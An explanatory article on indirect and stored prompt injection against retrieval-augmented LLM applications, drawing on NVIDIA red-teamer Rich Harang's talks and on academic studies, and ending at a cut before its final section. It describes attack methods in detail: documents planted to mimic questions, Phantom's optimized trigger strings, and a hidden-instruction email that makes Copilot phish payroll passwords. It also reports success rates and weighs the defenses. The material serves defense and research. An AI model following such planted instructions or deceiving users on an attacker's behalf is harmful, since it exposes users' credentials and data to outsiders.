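# Rich Harang on indirect and stored prompt injection in retrieval-augmented LLM applications

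## Prompt injection through retrieved documents, and the origins of Harang's work on it

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything it receives. Many applications now look up web pages, emails or company documents and give them to the model along with the user's question, so anyone who can write to one of those sources can get text to the model without opening the application. Security researchers call an attack by this route indirect prompt injection. Rich Harang, a principal security architect at the chip company NVIDIA, looks for it in working applications and advises the people who build them.

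Harang earned a doctorate in statistics in 2010 and then worked on machine learning for security at the US Army Research Laboratory, Sophos and Duo, according to his NVIDIA author page, *Rich Harang*. He joined NVIDIA in August 2022, according to his CV, *Richard E. Harang, Ph.D*, and works there with the AI Red Team, which attacks AI applications before they go into production so that their builders can fix the problems it finds. The team began publishing on prompt injection with two posts in August 2023 and another that November. Harang has since given two talks on the subject at Black Hat, a large security conference: *Practical LLM Security*, alone, on August 7, 2024, and *From Prompts to Pwns*, with his colleague Becca Lynch, on August 6, 2025. NVIDIA also lists him as an author of *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, posted in September 2025, and,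 with several colleagues, *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, posted that October.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Harang's examples come mostly from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Companies like it because it gives a model current or private information without retraining. In a 2024 talk, Harang said he spent so much time on RAG applications because they were among the most common his team saw.

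NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, from August 2023, illustrates retrieval-augmented generation with a toy application that answers questions about people's reading. The developer first fills a data store with the documents the application will search. An embedding model converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. When a user asks for Jim's favorite book, the application converts the question into an embedding too, finds the entries with the nearest embeddings, and retrieves a line stating that Jim's favorite is *The Hobbit*. It then combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved line into the context, which is all the text the model receives for this answer. The model uses this context to answer *The Hobbit*.

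Ordinary code runs these steps in a fixed order. Harang drew them as two loops, one for embedding and lookup and one for generating the answer. The user sees the question and the answer but usually not the assembled context between them. The search ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of the question. It doesn't account for who wrote them or why, so a malicious document on the right topic ranks as high as a legitimate one.

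### Why a pasted document can act as an instruction

At each step an LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | instructions, question, documents, answer so far)

The software draws one token at random from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it meets a stopping rule. Everything to the right of the bar is a single sequence. A developer can put labels around the retrieved documents, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence, and an attacker can type labels too. Lynch and Harang illustrated this in 2025 with a user who imitates the markers that close the user's part of the prompt, so that the text after them looks like the developer's.

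Older software had a comparable weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers learned to stop it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against treating prompt injection as the same problem, because the older fixes work by enforcing a separation between data and instructions. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (August 2023) explained that with LLMs the "control" plane (what the system should do) and the "data" plane (what it should do it to) cannot be separated, since one prompt contains both.

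One slide in Harang's 2024 talk shows a prompt with an instruction to translate a sentence into German. The sentence is itself an instruction to skip the translation and give the square root of 144. Harang shows three possible answers: the model may obey the sentence and answer 12, translate it, or translate it and then give the square root. All three are reasonable continuations of the text. A human translator would know from the situation which words were the client's instructions and which were the material to translate, but the model has to infer this from the words.

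Harang concluded from this slide and the ones around it that anyone who can provide input to an LLM can influence its output, so the model should sit inside its own security boundary and nothing downstream should automatically trust its output. He also said that LLMs do not reason and only make statistical predictions. That claim has not held up well, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even a system that reasons very well has to distinguish instructions from evidence when it receives both in one stream, and a skilled attacker can make that hard by disguising one as the other.

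Developers have since trained models to give some parts of the context priority over others. This makes injection less likely to succeed, but the model still reads its whole context as a single stream. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reported that frontier models are harder to manipulate, but that the red team could still subvert nearly all of them with enough time and expertise.

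### Direct, indirect and stored injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user who types the malicious text, and the effect normally stays within that user's own session, as NVIDIA noted in the Kill Chain post. Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its rules, usually takes this form, and in his 2024 slides Harang classes it as "still not a security issue" unless one squints. Direct injection becomes serious when the application can act on what the model writes. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, from November 2023, shows an attack in which a typed request made an application run code on its host machine, making the company running the service the victim.

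In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious text in outside content, and the application reads it on behalf of a user who doesn't know it is there. Just before his 2024 talk, Harang explained to a reporter how this differs from jailbreaking: "I stick something into this document database, and then it comes back" (TechTarget, *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs*, 2024). When another user later asks a question that retrieves the document, the injection activates in that user's session. In a jailbreak, the attacker receives the response they were trying to elicit.

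The attack Harang described there is what NVIDIA had named stored prompt injection in August 2023, an indirect injection that sits in a data store and acts whenever a search retrieves it. Instructions planted in a web page are an indirect injection when an assistant reads the page. If the application copies the page into its data store, the injection is stored, and it reaches every user whose question is similar enough to retrieve it until someone deletes the entry. Because of the random draw described above, an injection that fails on one retrieval may succeed on another. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted document takes over the model 1% of the time the model reads it, and that each reading is independent. Over 100 retrievals, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

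### The 2023 paper that set out the attack

The idea of an attack through retrieved content predates NVIDIA's posts by half a year. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. They worked at Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the firm sequire technology. Earlier researchers had shown that a user could hijack a model's task or make it reveal its hidden instructions, but they had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, an assumption that Greshake and colleagues dropped.

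In Greshake and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has no access to the victim's model or account, but plants text where the application is likely to search and waits for a user to ask a question that retrieves it. Once the text enters the context, the model may mislead the user, call any tools the application has, or send information out. Unlike someone who poisons training data, the attacker needs little skill and almost no knowledge of the model. They compared letting a model process untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

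They sorted the ways of delivering an injection into four groups:

- Passive delivery waits for retrieval. The text may sit on a web page that the attacker has pushed up the search rankings, in a code repository, or in files that a document-search tool reads.
- Active delivery sends the text to the target, for instance in an email that an assistant will process.
- User-driven delivery tricks people into pasting the text in themselves, say by altering what they copy from a website.
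- Hidden delivery disguises the text by encoding it, by placing it in an image, or by using a short first injection that makes the model fetch a longer one.

They built test chat applications on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. These applications could search, open the current web page, fetch URLs, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, all using content the researchers had prepared. They also tested two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. To avoid exposing the public to the Bing injections, they hid them in invisible comments in local web pages and had the Edge browser's chat sidebar read the pages. They classified the harms by what the attacker gains.

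| Class of harm | What Greshake and colleagues demonstrated | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The model coaxes out the user's real name, then leaks it through a link or a search query | Mock application, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The model promises a gift card and steers the user toward giving up account details | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The model recommends malicious links; an email assistant forwards the injection to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; mock application |
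| Intrusion | The model fetches fresh orders from the attacker, or saves the injection in its notes and reinfects itself later; a planted comment skews code suggestions | Mock application; GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The model gives false summaries, slants political answers, suppresses a newspaper or slips in advertising | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The model wastes time on hidden tasks, falls silent or garbles its own searches | Bing Chat |

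Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but left measuring success rates to future work, because a rate in open-ended conversation depends on what the user asks first, how convincing the model is and how long the manipulation lasts. They wrote that their injections often worked at the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required. The Copilot injection worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The paper therefore establishes that this attack route existed in products people were using in early 2023, but it provides little evidence of how often an attack would succeed. The models tested are also several generations old.

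Two of the qualitative findings have mattered more than any success rate would have. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, yet it followed the same kind of text when it appeared in a web page, because the filter checked only the user's input. The attacker also didn't need to script the deception. In one session, the injected text told the chatbot to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, but suggested no topics or techniques. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather, and the chatbot made small talk about the next day's plans, then moved on to the journalist's work and whether the journalist wrote under a real name.

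### From the paper to company applications

NVIDIA's early work began with flaws in three plug-ins for LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications, which it described in the first of the August 2023 posts. The flaws let an attacker run code, make the server fetch addresses of the attacker's choosing, or send commands to a database. The attacker in those examples was mostly the user. The post on data stores came a day later and applied the same diagnosis, the mixing of control and data, to text stored by someone other than the user.

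Company data stores were also the area where Greshake and colleagues had the least evidence. They mentioned poisoned document collections as a possible route in a single sentence, but tested none. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plug-ins, the products of the time that most resembled a company RAG system. Harang's 2024 talk addresses such systems. His team had helped test and secure dozens of deployed systems, and he limited the talk to problems they had observed in them. These include tampered summaries, wrong answers to questions and search results corrupted to target one person. He also lists more mundane faults that cause leaks without any injection, such as documents with the wrong permissions and logs that the wrong people could read, which an academic demonstration on a mock application would not have revealed.

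Harang gives no rates either. His slides list the kinds of failure but not how many systems had each one, and he changed minor details to protect privacy. In the October 2025 post, NVIDIA named insecure permissions on RAG data stores as one of the three most significant findings from dozens of assessments, again without figures. Together, the paper and the talks make a strong case that the attack is real and occurs in ordinary business software, but a builder can't use them to estimate the odds for a particular application.

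Where NVIDIA's later advice agrees with the 2023 paper, it is partly because some of the same people wrote both. Kai Greshake, the paper's first author, appears on the NVIDIA team slide in Harang's August 2024 talk, which also credits him with one of the exploits it presents. He appears again on the 2025 slide, and his NVIDIA author page lists him with Harang on the October 2025 post.

Greshake and colleagues wrote to alert researchers, and they considered three ways to detect an injection: filtering retrieved text, using a second model as a supervisor, and monitoring the model's internal workings for anomalies. They warned that a filter might miss encoded text and that a supervisor might miss disinformation. They called the third approach promising, but wrote that researchers still needed to investigate thoroughly how well all three resist evasion. Harang, by contrast, addresses people who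 have an application to ship, and he assumes that some injection will get through. His working rule is to treat the model's output as something an attacker can control, and he defines the attacker as "anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt".

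## Tracing who can put text before the model, and what a poisoned document does

In 2024, Harang defined an attacker as anyone who can get content into a prompt, regardless of motive, skill or job title, so the builder's first job is to find out who those people are. They include a colleague who can edit the company wiki, a stranger who knows an employee's email address, and anyone who can comment on a web page that the application reads. Harang warned that RAG and plug-ins "massively expand the set of potential attackers", and he told builders to treat external data as application input and ask who else can provide it. According to ZenML's *Security Learnings from LLM Production Deployments*, a summary of the talk, his team asks where each application's data comes from and where it goes, and there are usually far more inputs than the developers imagined.

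In NVIDIA's Kill Chain post, the attacker's first question is also which routes carry data they control into the model.

### The routes into the context

Lynch and Harang drew a diagram of these routes in 2025 and labelled it incomplete. The table below combines their diagram with examples from the pair's talks and NVIDIA's posts.

| Route into the context | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| The user's question | The user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in |
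| Documents in the data store | Anyone who can edit, upload or share a document that the application indexes, or fill in a form that feeds it |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page, or post a comment or bug report on one |
| Tool descriptions and tool outputs | The tool's maker, and whoever supplied the data the tool returns |
| Conversation history, memory kept between sessions, the model's working notes | The model, and so anyone whose text influenced it earlier |
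| Messages from other AI agents | Anyone who can write to those agents' inputs |

Conversation history and memory are easy to leave off such a list because they seem to belong to the application. Lynch and Harang's diagram shows them as both destinations for the model's output and sources of its input. An injection that gets into memory can therefore come back in a later session, even after someone has deleted the document that carried it.

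The list also has to include people who no longer have access. In its August 2023 post on stored injection, NVIDIA advised builders to consider everyone who has ever had write access to a source, since a contractor's text stays in the wiki after the contractor's account closes.

The Kill Chain post uses an example RAG application to show how a builder can overlook a way for untrusted text to reach the model. The valuable documents are behind access control, and a builder might reasonably consider that enough. But the attacker discovers by experimenting that the application also collects comments from a developer forum. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions in invisible characters, and a routine ingestion job copies it into the same database as the protected documents, without anyone breaking the access control. Lynch told the 2025 audience, "The real question is where untrusted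 data can be introduced" (SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025)).

### Retrieval first, then obedience

Write access alone doesn't give an attacker control of an answer. The search has to retrieve the poisoned text for the victim's question, and the model then has to act on it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(text retrieved) × P(model acts on it, given that it was retrieved)

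Researchers increasingly measure separately whether poisoned text reaches a system and whether it fools the system. *Architecture Matters* (2026) does this for several RAG designs. An attack can fail at either step. In one document collection that *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested, the system retrieved the planted texts together only 44.4% of the time, and the attack as a whole succeeded 11.1% of the time.

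NVIDIA's toy application about people's reading shows both steps. Users add their preferences through a web form. Instead of a title, an attacker enters "What books do they enjoy?", followed by claims that all other information is out of date and that everyone's favorite is *The Divine Comedy*. Another user then asks what books Sonia Young enjoys. NVIDIA gave no similarity scores, so the ones here are invented.

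| Rank | Entry in the data store | Similarity to the question (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonia Young liked *Sherlock Holmes* | 0.86 |
| 2 | The attacker's line | 0.74 |
| 3 | Maria Mayer's preferences | 0.61 |
| 4 | Jeremy Waters's preferences | 0.57 |

If the application retrieves only the top result, the attacker's line is left out of the prompt and the model answers *Sherlock Holmes*. Retrieving the top two results puts both lines in the prompt, and the model may then answer *The Divine Comedy*.

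The planted line imitates a question because the search matches text by meaning, and another question on the same subject is very close. If the line scored only 0.50 without its opening, it would rank last and the model would never read the rest. The word "they" lets the line match questions about anybody. An attacker who cared only about Sonia could use her name and perhaps score 0.90, taking first place, but the line would do worse on questions about Maria. The technique is still in use. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) put the target question at the front of each planted document to raise its similarity.

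Retrieving only one result is therefore a weak defense. It also makes the application worse, because many questions need more than one document to answer.

### The Phantom attack

An attacker can also use software to find the matching text. In 2024 Harang cited *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), which describes single documents built to be retrieved only when a question contains a chosen trigger, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. He summarized the method as finding tokens that match the concept, appending instructions and adding the result to the data store, and his next slide reads, "Unfortunately, this is just how RAG works."

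A Phantom passage has a string that attracts the search, a string that weakens the model's safety training, and a command. To make the first string, the researchers took n ordinary questions q₁ … qₙ, made a copy of each with the trigger t added, and looked for a passage p that minimizes

L = (1/n) Σ [sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ + t)]

where sim is the similarity between two embeddings. Making L small pushes the passage away from ordinary questions and toward those with the trigger. The software starts from placeholder tokens and works through the string, swapping each token for the one it estimates will lower L most. This step matters, because passages that simply repeated the trigger word never reached the top five results. Length matters too. With "Xbox" as the trigger, a 32-token string missed 82.3% of the relevant questions and a 128-token string missed 4%.

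A similar search produces the second string by looking for tokens that make the model begin its reply with the attacker's chosen words. Even without this string, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B followed commands to refuse to answer or to disparage a brand.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran their main tests on a collection of more than eight million passages, giving the model five at a time. Across six triggers, the search retrieved the planted document for 89% to 100% of the questions that contained the trigger. A command to express hatred of the brand or person worked on 80% to 96% of questions for four small open models, compared with 0% without an attack. For the trigger "LeBron James", the search retrieved the document for 96% of questions and Llama 3 8B obeyed on 96%, so it seems to have obeyed whenever it saw the command. The refusal results, 67% to 100%, are less impressive because the two Gemma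 models already refused about half the questions without any attack.

The refusal command worked less often on larger models. It succeeded on 51% to 68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4, even though the researchers couldn't tune the text to either model. Each figure is based on 25 questions and three runs.

Phantom is also less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the search uses. A passage tuned to one open embedding model reached the top five results only 16% of the time on a fine-tuned version of it, and never on two unrelated models. That gives some support to Harang's suggestion not to use an off-the-shelf embedding model. But the researchers also attacked ChatRTX, NVIDIA's program for searching files on a PC, without knowing its embedding model. Their "Xbox" document was the top result. In a second test, they hid one file among roughly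 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and a question containing the word "credit" made the model recite the emails it had retrieved. They reported the attack to NVIDIA. They gave no success rate for these demonstrations, but the results show that an obscure choice of embedding model won't reliably keep a planted document out.

### Measurements on newer models

The models tested in Phantom are now several generations old, and Zhurekbay and colleagues ran a more recent test. Their attacker can add one document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the target question, the right answer and the wrong answer to promote, but nothing about the system. They compared five styles of planted text on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three public collections and keeping only questions the system answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the lowest and highest success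 rates across the three collections for four of the styles and four of the models.

| Style of planted text | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the wrong answer | 61–73% | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% |
| Direct injection | 41–57% | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% |
| Presents the right answer as outdated | 70–85% | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% |
| Names the right answer and explains it away | 86–94% | 41–61% | 62–77% | 31–44% |

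Safety does not improve steadily with newer models. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o in every row, and a builder who tested only the last style would have been far too confident in GPT-5.5.

The poisoned text that worked best against GPT-5.5 described the right answer as outdated, as did the planted line in NVIDIA's book example three years earlier. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it learned in training to check a flat falsehood, but not a claim that something has changed since. If so, company data stores are especially exposed, because companies build them to hold information that changes, such as prices, policies and staff lists.

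Most of these texts contain false evidence rather than commands, so a filter that looks for instructions would find little in them. Zhurekbay and colleagues distinguish such texts from prompt injection, but the result for the victim is the same.

Once the poisoned passage was in the context of two small models, the attack succeeded 83% to 93% of the time, whether the passage appeared alone or with 19 clean ones. Its position among the retrieved documents made almost no difference. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested defenses that act after the poisoning. Rewording the user's question before the search usually did little. Having the model weigh the retrieved passages against its own knowledge cut the direct injection's success rate on GPT-5.2 to between 7% and 9%, but the rate on GPT-5-mini was still 60% to 67%. This defense also requires the model to already know the answer, which it rarely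 will for a company's private documents.

These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the study counts any reply that contains the wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. *Architecture Matters* counts an attack as successful only when the reply contains the wrong answer and doesn't give the right one.

*Semantic Chameleon* found a similar spread among other models. Across 15 attack scenarios, success rates ranged from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 60%, but it mostly acknowledged the planted material without passing on the harmful instructions, and only 6.7% of its answers counted as safety violations. With 15 scenarios, one more success raises a score by almost seven points, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is more reliable than the ranking of the models in between.

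### What the attacks look like to the victim

Of the effects Harang's team saw in practice, a tampered summary is the easiest to achieve when the user picks the document, because the planted text doesn't have to appear in search results first. The attack produces wrong answers the same way as in the book example, though the subject may be more serious. NVIDIA's 2023 post describes a hypothetical application for looking up medications, where planted text could list false side effects or recommend a dangerous dose.

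In a case from Harang's 2024 talk, an attacker corrupted one person's results just by writing a malicious Google document and sharing it with them. The victim would get no alert about the new file and would see only the assistant's answer in its usual form. Anyone who can share a document with an employee can do this, including strangers if the company accepts files from outside.

Such an attack is hard to notice because the permissions work as intended. The assistant searches only the documents each user is allowed to read, and the victim has access to the poisoned one. A colleague who asks the same question, or a tester trying to reproduce the complaint, gets the correct answer because neither can read that document. In the October 2025 post, NVIDIA wrote that such narrow targeting makes detection extremely difficult.

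In the 2025 case, Lynch and Harang demonstrated an attack by email on Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and documents. Anyone who could email the victim could plant the text. The message contained instructions for what to do if the user asked about payroll. Witts (2025), in *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, says these instructions were hidden. Because they mention payroll, they also help the search match the email to a payroll question, much as the imitation question does in the book example.

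On the slides, an employee asks where to find her payroll information. The assistant tells her to re-authenticate and asks for her email address and password. After she enters them, it gives her a link that looks like the company's payroll address but sends her credentials to the attacker. Witts reported that Microsoft responded by redacting external links. Researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around this protection.

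Employees learn to distrust a stranger's email that asks for a password, but here the request comes from the company's own assistant, in answer to the employee's own question. Being asked to log in again before seeing payroll data is also normal. The assistant shows no sign of a problem until someone asks about payroll. The employee doesn't have to open the poisoned email, because the assistant's search retrieves its text.

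## Controlling what enters the data store and who can read it

In the October 2025 post, NVIDIA treats broad write access and faulty read permissions as separate weaknesses, because a company can have one without the other. Broad write access lets an attacker add text to the data store, which can poison the assistant even when every read permission is correct, as in the shared-document case. Faulty read permissions expose private data, with or without an attacker. For example, a store that only the HR department can write to may still show salaries to anyone who asks.

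### Provenance and limits on what people can write

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it. In its August 2023 post on stored injection, NVIDIA told developers to consider the provenance of everything that enters the store. A developer who stores the source and author with each entry can exclude risky sources before the search runs. The Kill Chain post also recommends tracking data throughout its life, so that a team that finds one poisoned entry can quickly remove the rest.

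*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defenses that hold up against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attack to the defense, tend to use properties an attacker can't easily manipulate. This is another reason to rely on provenance, since rewording a forum comment doesn't change where it came from. Provenance doesn't show that a text is safe, though, because if a trusted employee pastes a poisoned web page into the company wiki, the record shows the employee's name.

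Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the data store. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works by where each attack or defense acts. Of 64 attack papers, 42 describe attacks that begin by poisoning the store, but only 4 of 56 defense papers focus mainly on protecting it. The team chose most of its sample from 552 eligible works, so the exact ratio depends partly on its judgment.

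Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs. NVIDIA applied the principle to the format and content of entries as well as to who may contribute them. In the example about people's reading, it suggested limiting the length of entries, parsing them and transforming them into another format. The attacker's line is about 150 characters long, so a 60-character limit would block it and still fit most titles. A stricter system could match each entry against a library catalogue and store only the catalogue number, so none of the attacker's text would be stored. The attacker could still lie about their own favorite book, and readers of obscure books would not find them in the catalogue.

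Length limits are much less effective for ordinary documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested planted texts of at most 100 words, and a company can't ban documents that short.

For free text, the Kill Chain post suggests rephrasing content before it enters the store. This should work best against strings like Phantom's, which depend on an exact sequence of tokens. It should be less effective against a plain claim that a policy has changed, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the claim. If an LLM does the rephrasing, it is also exposed to the injection. Rephrasing also works poorly for contracts and dosage instructions, where people need the original wording. Stripping out invisible characters, which NVIDIA also recommends, takes almost no effort and would have exposed the hidden text in the forum comment.

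NVIDIA also suggests periodically looking for unusual embeddings and having a person review them. But text planted to match people's questions may also resemble the legitimate documents that answer them. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection to defenses that rely on poisoned data looking abnormal.

Several planted documents are easier to find than one because they tend to resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases in which a search had retrieved poisoned documents. In 896, the poisoned documents were closer to each other than to the clean ones, and in 862, a clustering program put all the poisoned ones in a single group. But a single planted document has no others to be grouped with, and Phantom and DenialRAG each needed only one.

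More elaborate checks help, but they slow down answers. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined clustering, a search for the typical structure of planted text, and an LLM that checks the evidence for consistency. Against an attacker who knew the design and paraphrased the planted text to evade the structural check, adding the consistency check cut the success rate from 32% to 15%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds to every question.

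### When outsiders have to be able to write

Some applications are useful because other people can write to them. An assistant that summarizes the day's email, for example, has to read messages from strangers. NVIDIA concedes that restricting write access often damages the feature people wanted. The October 2025 post and Harang's 2024 talk offer several compromises.

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs |
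|---|---|---|
| Exclude external email, or search it as a separate source | A stranger's message mixing with internal documents in one answer | Exclusion loses the summary of outside mail; separate searches leave the user to combine a customer's request with the internal price list |
| Let users search only their own documents, or only their organization's | Files shared from outside | The search misses clients' and partners' files, and the narrower setting misses colleagues' work too |
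| Use a specialized assistant with vetted sources for subjects such as HR | Planted text from email or shared folders | Someone has to maintain the sources, and the assistant can't use anything outside them |
| Link to the source documents in each answer | A reader accepting a claim without seeing where it came from | Checking takes time, and protects only people who do it |

Harang called the use of vetted sources the key lesson of the shared-document case. It would also have blocked the payroll email, since an assistant limited to official HR pages wouldn't have searched the inbox. The employee loses this protection by asking a general assistant instead, so the application would need to send payroll questions to the HR-only assistant.

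Limiting the search to the organization's documents still leaves a risk from dishonest employees and stolen accounts. Ordinary code should attach source links from the search results, because a model under an attacker's control could cite a document it never used.

NVIDIA also suggests checking that retrieved documents are on topic. This check may catch a document that departs from its subject, but it could miss a planted text about payroll when the question is also about payroll.

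### Whether filters can prevent stored injection

NVIDIA's two posts from August 2023 differ less than their wording suggests about how much these measures can achieve. In the post on LangChain, NVIDIA wrote that prompt injection attacks "cannot be effectively mitigated", but it still recommended sanitizing input. The next day it wrote that developers "can prevent stored prompt injection attacks" by sanitizing input, as they would in older software, though in the conclusion it wrote only of mitigating the risk.

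Whether sanitizing can prevent injection depends on what the store accepts. If a form accepts only catalogue numbers, "prevent" is fair, because the attacker has nowhere to put an instruction. If the store accepts prose, the developer needs a filter to detect malicious text, and filters make mistakes. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one gets through is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. With a filter that stops 99.9%, the chance still reaches 63% at 1,000 attempts. A filter therefore can't prevent injection by someone persistent. It still reduces the risk, so "cannot be effectively mitigated" is too strong. The 99% filter lets through one attempt in 100 on average, and a casual attacker may try only once.

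Real attempts aren't independent, either. An attacker gains nothing by submitting the same text 100 times to a filter that always gives it the same verdict, but one who learns from each rejection does better than this arithmetic predicts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attacks for 500 rounds and found that attackers probed for a long period before breaking through. The strongest defenses that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds before failing. Those were direct injections, but they show that a defense that passes a short test can still fail a longer one.

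Filters have done poorly in tests against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject more legitimate documents. A filter that wrongly flags just 1% of a 100,000-document store leaves someone with 1,000 documents to review.

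Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Someone who posts a forum comment and waits for a company to collect it usually gets no such feedback, so a filter that screens text before it enters a data store may do better than those figures suggest. The advantage is smaller if the company uses a publicly available filter, because the attacker can practice on a copy.

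Filters are less useful when the injections they miss are effective. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two filters in production use and found that the attacks they missed worked 39% to 44% of the time, about as often as the ones they caught. The filters missed 53% to 68% of all the attacks that worked.

The most favorable recent result comes from a filter that removes injected instructions instead of rejecting the whole text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks designed by people succeeded less than 1% of the time against the filter, though some stronger attacks generated by an LLM still got through.

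Filters can still be worth using because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers, and other defenses can catch some of what they miss. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter alone cut the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. Stricter prompt structure brought it down to 23.4%, and the complete set of defenses to 8.7%. Nasr and colleagues similarly called filters "useful—but limited".

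The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers LLMs inherently confusable. He recommends making attacks harder and designing the system to limit the damage. He is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording, and of any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

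Harang had reached this position by 2024, when one of his slides read "Guardrails are supplementary". His example was a company that blocks every mention of a secret project. If a user enters part of the project's name, the assistant replies that it can't find anything, so the user keeps adding letters. When the full name produces a refusal instead, the user knows that the project exists. Harang concluded that the right way to keep a model from leaking data is not to give it access.

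### How read permissions fail

Companies already decide who may open which documents, but those permissions may not carry over to the data store the model reads from. NVIDIA's October 2025 post lists three common ways this failure occurs.

**The settings are wrong at the source.** If permissions are set incorrectly in, say, Google Workspace, the application copies the error into its own store. Harang said in 2024 that people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions, while RAG systems are very good at search. A salary spreadsheet that the whole company can open may go unnoticed in an obscure folder for years, until someone asks the assistant about pay and it retrieves the file. Harang advised removing messy sources until someone has cleaned them up, though this leaves the assistant with less information in the meantime. He also suggested using the assistant itself to find badly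 protected files.

**The read token has too much privilege.** A token is a credential that a program uses to open documents. The program that fills the store often has a token that opens everything. If it copies the text without the permissions, every user can search what the program could read. Microsoft (2026) published a design for SharePoint, its document-sharing system, that copies the list of permitted users and groups into the search index and filters results by the signed-in user's identity. Microsoft also restricts the copying program to selected sites. However, Microsoft warns that its search service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and might not enforce permissions on a file that has more.

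Microsoft acknowledges that later permission changes in SharePoint don't automatically reach an index built this way. If an employee leaves the HR team at 9 a.m. and the index updates at midnight, the assistant will keep retrieving HR files for that person for 15 hours. Checking each document's permissions against the source when the user asks would prevent this, but it would slow the answer and make the assistant depend on the source system being available.

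Checking the permissions of the person asking may not be enough if someone else will read the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) describe an outsider, Bob, who emails an employee, Alice. Hidden text in the email directs her AI assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on a date whose day matches the figure in millions. Alice asks for a draft reply, sees a harmless-looking suggestion of May 7 and sends it, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. Alice was entitled to see the figure, so checking only her permissions would have allowed the search.

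If A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the usual rule admits d when

asker ∈ A(d)

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, would instead require

{asker} ∪ {recipients} ⊆ A(d)

When a document fails this test, the assistant must ask Alice for explicit consent or leave the document out. This rule would have stopped Bob even if no one detected his hidden text. It would also keep most internal documents out of replies to customers unless an employee approved them, and Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much less useful that would make the assistant.

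### Why the model shouldn't decide who has access

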